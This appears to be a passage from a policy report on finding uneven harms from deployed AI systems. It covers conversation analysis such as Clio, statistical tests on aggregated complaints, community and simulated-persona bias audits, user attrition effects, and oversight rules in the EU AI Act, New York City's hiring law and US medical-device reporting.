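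Clio has revealed needs and problems that its operators had not thought to look for. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about care for the elderly, a need that a test written by young English speakers could easily leave out. Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety filters had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with résumés and job applications. The researchers suspect that the personal details in a résumé looked like an attempt to track someone. If the company blocked answers because of such flags, it would systematically disadvantage job seekers for a reason unrelated to safety.

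However, Clio groups conversations by what people asked, not by whether the answer suited them. A user with Addison's disease who asks about diet is grouped with everyone else who asks about diet. An analyst could have Clio extract other information, such as whether the user had to correct the model, but that would miss people who accept bad advice. Clio also has no data on what happens after the conversation ends, so Tamkin and colleagues recommend using surveys and other studies alongside it.

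Rare needs are the hardest for Clio to find, because it protects privacy by discarding groups with few conversations or few users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of the cutoff. Suppose one user in 10,000 has Addison's disease, and 2% of these users' conversations are about diet. A sample of a million conversations would contain about two of these, and Anthropic would need a sample of about 25 million to reach 50.

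Lowering the cutoff would expose the people who are easiest to identify. Even the current protections don't guarantee privacy, because *CLIOPATRA* describes ways to extract private information from summaries like Clio's. To catch people who abuse its models, Anthropic already runs Clio without the cutoff and lets only a few authorized staff see the results. A similar compromise could help find rare needs, if users accepted it.

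### When complaints add up to a pattern

Complaints are useful because they begin with a harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test the company built from ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as factually wrong. Among other things, the test measures whether a new model repeats the same error. This is a good way to stop known errors from coming back, but a list of errors doesn't show whether one group suffers more of them than another. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many individual experiences make sense only in combination. It adds that systems that never combine their reports seem to have had little effect beyond the reports themselves.

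In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) work out when a collection of reports shows that a system harms one group more than others. They compare a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. If women over 65 make up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but 17.5% of those who report an unfair refusal, they are overrepresented among the reports by a factor of 1.75.

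The group might simply complain more readily, so the method also needs an assumption about reporting. If the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per actual harm as the average applicant, then

relative risk ≥ overrepresentation / over-reporting = 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4

The women suffer unfair refusals at least 40% more often than applicants in general.

Reports arrive one at a time and an administrator wants to check them as they come, so Dai and colleagues use tests that allow this, including a version of the betting method for monitoring adherence. They run one test for every combination of characteristics, such as age, sex and race, and make each test stricter to allow for the number of combinations. Nobody has to guess in advance which group is affected, but the reports must contain the relevant characteristic. For example, these tests would also have missed the parents in Amsterdam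 if the report form had not asked about children.

Dai and colleagues first tried this on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for any group at least twice as common among the reports as among the vaccinated. The betting test would have singled out men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. However, the researchers knew which side effect to look for, and someone monitoring a new AI system may not.

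Their second trial used records of mortgage refusals at three large US lenders. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them under different assumptions about who would complain. With 115 groups, the betting test flagged its first group after about 400 to 640 reports at a threshold of 1.2, and after 4,600 to 16,400 at a threshold of 1.8. The groups it flagged had a real problem, since lenders refused their financially healthy members at 1.65 to 1.98 times the average rate. A faster test was less reliable. In one scenario, where applicants with the weakest finances complained most, that rate was only 5% above average in the groups the faster test flagged. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish bias by itself.

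### Audits by users and communities

People can also look for problems together before any of them has a complaint to file. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 16 queer attendees of an AI conference examined four kinds of system. Each group of four had 30 minutes and a worksheet with questions such as whose data the developers had included.

The group that examined a therapy chatbot for queer teenagers worried that its training transcripts might treat being queer as an illness. Another group considered a free chatbot that shows ads and pointed out that a user who talks about coming out might see ads for conversion therapy. Participants also thought that an imperfect chatbot may be better than nothing for a teenager who cannot safely see a therapist, a benefit that a list of harms would leave out.

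These harms are specific and plausible, and a general accuracy test would not check for any of them. But the participants discussed types of system rather than testing actual products, so their concerns are hypotheses. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a technical audit of the same systems for comparison, and so cannot show that the workshop found anything an audit would miss. The participants also had backgrounds in AI, and people without such backgrounds might notice other problems.

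Users do not notice some harms. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) observes that community audits rely on people to report bad experiences, and can miss harms that develop through someone's interactions with a personalized tool. The Indian writers whose essays shifted toward American style may have been content with the suggestions and so had nothing to report.

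It also matters who the auditors are. Companies often recruit them through online marketplaces for small paid tasks. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with teachers in Hawai'i, warns that this may not be the most productive approach, and a recent experiment with paid online workers shows one reason why.

### Searching with simulated people

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in everyday decisions without involving any users. They took activities from a national survey of how Americans spend their time and had GPT-5.4 turn each into a choice between two reasonable actions. The model then played 20 invented people from each of several groups, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. In one case, only 25% of "very conservative" characters filled in the census online, while all characters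 with other ideologies did.

The researchers kept 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. They were looking for such cases and rewrote a failed scenario up to three times, so chance alone could have produced as many as 150 from the 804 combinations they tried. Most of the differences must still be real features of the model's behavior. When two other models replayed 306 of the cases, the groups' choices fell in the same order more than 92% of the time. However, those models played the same invented characters, whose personalities and preferences a language model had written. If the characters were stereotypes, any model that played them faithfully would reproduce the pattern.

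Next, 500 adults in the United States compared pairs from those 306 cases and chose which one more urgently needed a review for bias. Two participants shown the same pair picked the same case 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. When all the choices were combined, however, 36 cases ranked clearly above average in urgency and 34 clearly below, a total of 70 compared with the roughly 17 that chance would produce.

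One weakness of this kind of audit, evident in participants' explanations, is that some of them dismissed a difference because it matched their own stereotype. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger approached. One participant objected that the AI made women look fearful, while another found the choice realistic. Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority. One in which every non-binary character insisted on making their own name tag ranked 276th out of 306. Alexander and colleagues could not establish why these cases ranked so low, but they recommend including people from the groups concerned and recording minority opinions.

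Simulation can replace some of the search for problems. It covers hundreds of situations cheaply, exposes nobody to harm, and can be repeated for every new version. It cannot show how often a problem occurs in real use or whether it hurts anyone, because a real assistant has to infer who its user is, and the user may correct it. Simulation also cannot reveal a need that the model does not already associate with a group. If the model generates twenty non-binary characters who all want privacy, developers cannot learn from them what real non-binary users find difficult.

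The atlas is therefore most useful as a list of suspicions to check in live use. For example, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as apps and forms, in 40% of the relevant decisions, compared with 57% for White, Black and Asian characters. A company that runs a real assistant could check whether the assistant phones clinics for some users and books online for others. Alexander and colleagues point out that a phone call leaves fewer records for a later complaint. OpenAI similarly explains in its GPT-5.1 system card that live measurements can show how common a risk is, while its tests before release concentrate on situations closer to the worst case.

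### People who leave or stay silent

Live data come from people who are still using the system, so if those it serves badly give up, the results will look better even though the system hasn't improved. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups start using a chatbot that serves 90% of group A and 60% of group B well. Each month, half of the remaining badly served users leave, and everyone else stays.

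| | Group A: users left | Group A: well served | Group B: users left | Group B: well served | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 60% | 30 |
| After 1 month | 950 | 95% | 800 | 75% | 20 |
| After 2 months | 925 | 97% | 700 | 86% | 12 |
| After 3 months | 912 | 99% | 650 | 92% | 6 |

A company that surveyed its current users after three months would report a gap of 6 points and a steady improvement.

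A complaint system can miss a harm in the same way if victims in one group complain less often. Suppose group B makes up 20% of users, and a system harms 10% of them but only 5% of everyone else. If all victims are equally likely to complain, group B will file a third of the complaints, and the method of Dai and colleagues can detect the problem. If victims in group B are half as likely to complain as other victims, the group will file exactly 20%, and the complaints won't show that it is harmed more. If they are a quarter as likely, the group will file 11% and seem better off than everyone else.

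This makes complaints better evidence of problems than of their absence. If a group that tends to keep quiet is still overrepresented in the reports, its situation is probably worse than they suggest, but a group's absence from the reports doesn't show that it is doing well.

How much this distorts the picture of any particular AI system is uncertain, but related cases suggest that it happens. Couples left the medical match when it failed them, and many Black hosts on Airbnb never turned on the pricing tool. The workshop participants in *Queering the Audits* described a subtler form, in which creators who expect a platform to remove their images learn to censor themselves. The platform's records then show fewer removals, even though the creators are more restricted than before.

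The distortion can also make a service look worse than it is. People who found a job with a chatbot's help have no reason to come back, so the users who remain are those it has not yet helped. A high departure rate therefore does not prove that the service is bad, and an organization has to find out why people left.

The simplest remedy is to keep counting everyone who started. In the example, group B lost 35% of its users in three months and group A lost 9%, which is a clear warning even if every remaining user is happy. The organization can then contact a random sample of former users from each group. If 30% of those from group B and 10% of those from group A say the system failed them, about 60 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

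Many people surveyed will not answer, and those with the worst experience may be the least willing. If half of a sample responds and a fifth of them report a failure, the true share in the full sample could be from 10% to 60%. Payment, a short questionnaire and a choice of languages would narrow this range by raising the response rate.

A list of people who started using the system still leaves out those who never tried it. A hospital or city can compare its users with everyone who was eligible, and ask a sample of the non-users what put them off. It can also collect reports from others who see the harm. Manufacturers and health professionals must report certain events to the US vaccine database, so it does not rely only on patients. Librarians who help people with online forms, or caseworkers who take over when a chatbot fails, could similarly report harm from AI systems.

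### What the EU will require

A developer can study conversations but rarely learns what users did next. An employer or hospital using the system knows what it decided, though it may know little about the model. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, advises organizations that deploy a system to test for bias in their own setting. They can easily ignore such advice, so whether they test depends largely on what the law requires.

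The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules. They apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, welfare and the courts. Article 14 requires developers to design such a system so that people can oversee it and override its output. Those people must be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias. The article does not mention selective adherence. Oversight must also aim to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, so a regulator could argue that the article covers uneven overrides too, but it does not clearly require anyone to compare adherence between groups.

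The Act divides monitoring between the organization that uses a system and its developer. Under Article 26, the user organization must assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it according to the developer's instructions, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Under Article 72, the developer must collect and analyze data on how the system performs throughout its life. Selective adherence could be missed under this arrangement, because the developer has to do the analysis but the user organization holds the records of final decisions. Six months of logs may also be too short, since a small office can need well over a year of cases to detect an adherence gap.

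None of these high-risk duties is in effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Even then, the Act will not cover most systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities will eventually have to make theirs comply. This exception is poorly suited to emergent bias, which can appear without any change in design.

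The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Organizations that avoided recording ethnicity or disability for fear of breaking privacy law may now have a lawful way to do so.

A general chatbot is usually not high-risk just because people ask it about their health or debts, so this part of the Act does not require companies to run anything like Clio or the name study. Anthropic ran Clio and OpenAI ran the name study voluntarily.

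### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), already requires yearly audits of automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must compare each tool's results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

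The audit examines the tool's output, not the final human decision. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of men and 45% of women for an interview. The impact ratio is 0.90, which is above the 0.80 minimum in a common American rule of thumb. Recruiters then interview 90% of the recommended men, 70% of the recommended women and nobody else. As a result, 45% of all the men and 31.5% of all the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.70, but the employer can still publish 0.90.

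The law also applies only to tools that "substantially" assist or replace a person's decision. An employer whose recruiters often override the tool may conclude that it needs no audit, even though selective adherence would arise in those overrides. Disability and age are not among the categories the auditor must compare.

In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's agency reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the agency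 handled complaints inconsistently and did little checking on its own initiative. Waiting for complaints works especially badly in hiring, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how a tool treated anyone else. The agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions. The law can cover what recruiters do with an AI system's recommendation, which New York's audit does not. But the prohibition can't help anyone until someone discovers the discrimination.

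### Medical devices in the United States

US oversight of medical devices relies heavily on reports of individual injuries. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and hospitals have a similar duty. Patients and doctors can report voluntarily. These rules cover AI software that counts as a medical device.

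Reporting works best when a device visibly fails, but an adherence gap involves no malfunction. If doctors dismiss a correct AI diagnosis more often for patients with dark skin, as some may have done in the experiment by Groh and colleagues, each case looks like an ordinary mistake by a doctor, and nobody has a reason to report the software. To find the pattern, someone has to record patients' skin tone and combine many cases. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance encouraging manufacturers to plan for monitoring their AI devices in use, but its guidance is not binding.

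A 2016 law excludes some software that advises doctors from the legal definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the program. The exclusion assumes that doctors who can check a recommendation will do so, but research on automation bias gives good reason to doubt this.
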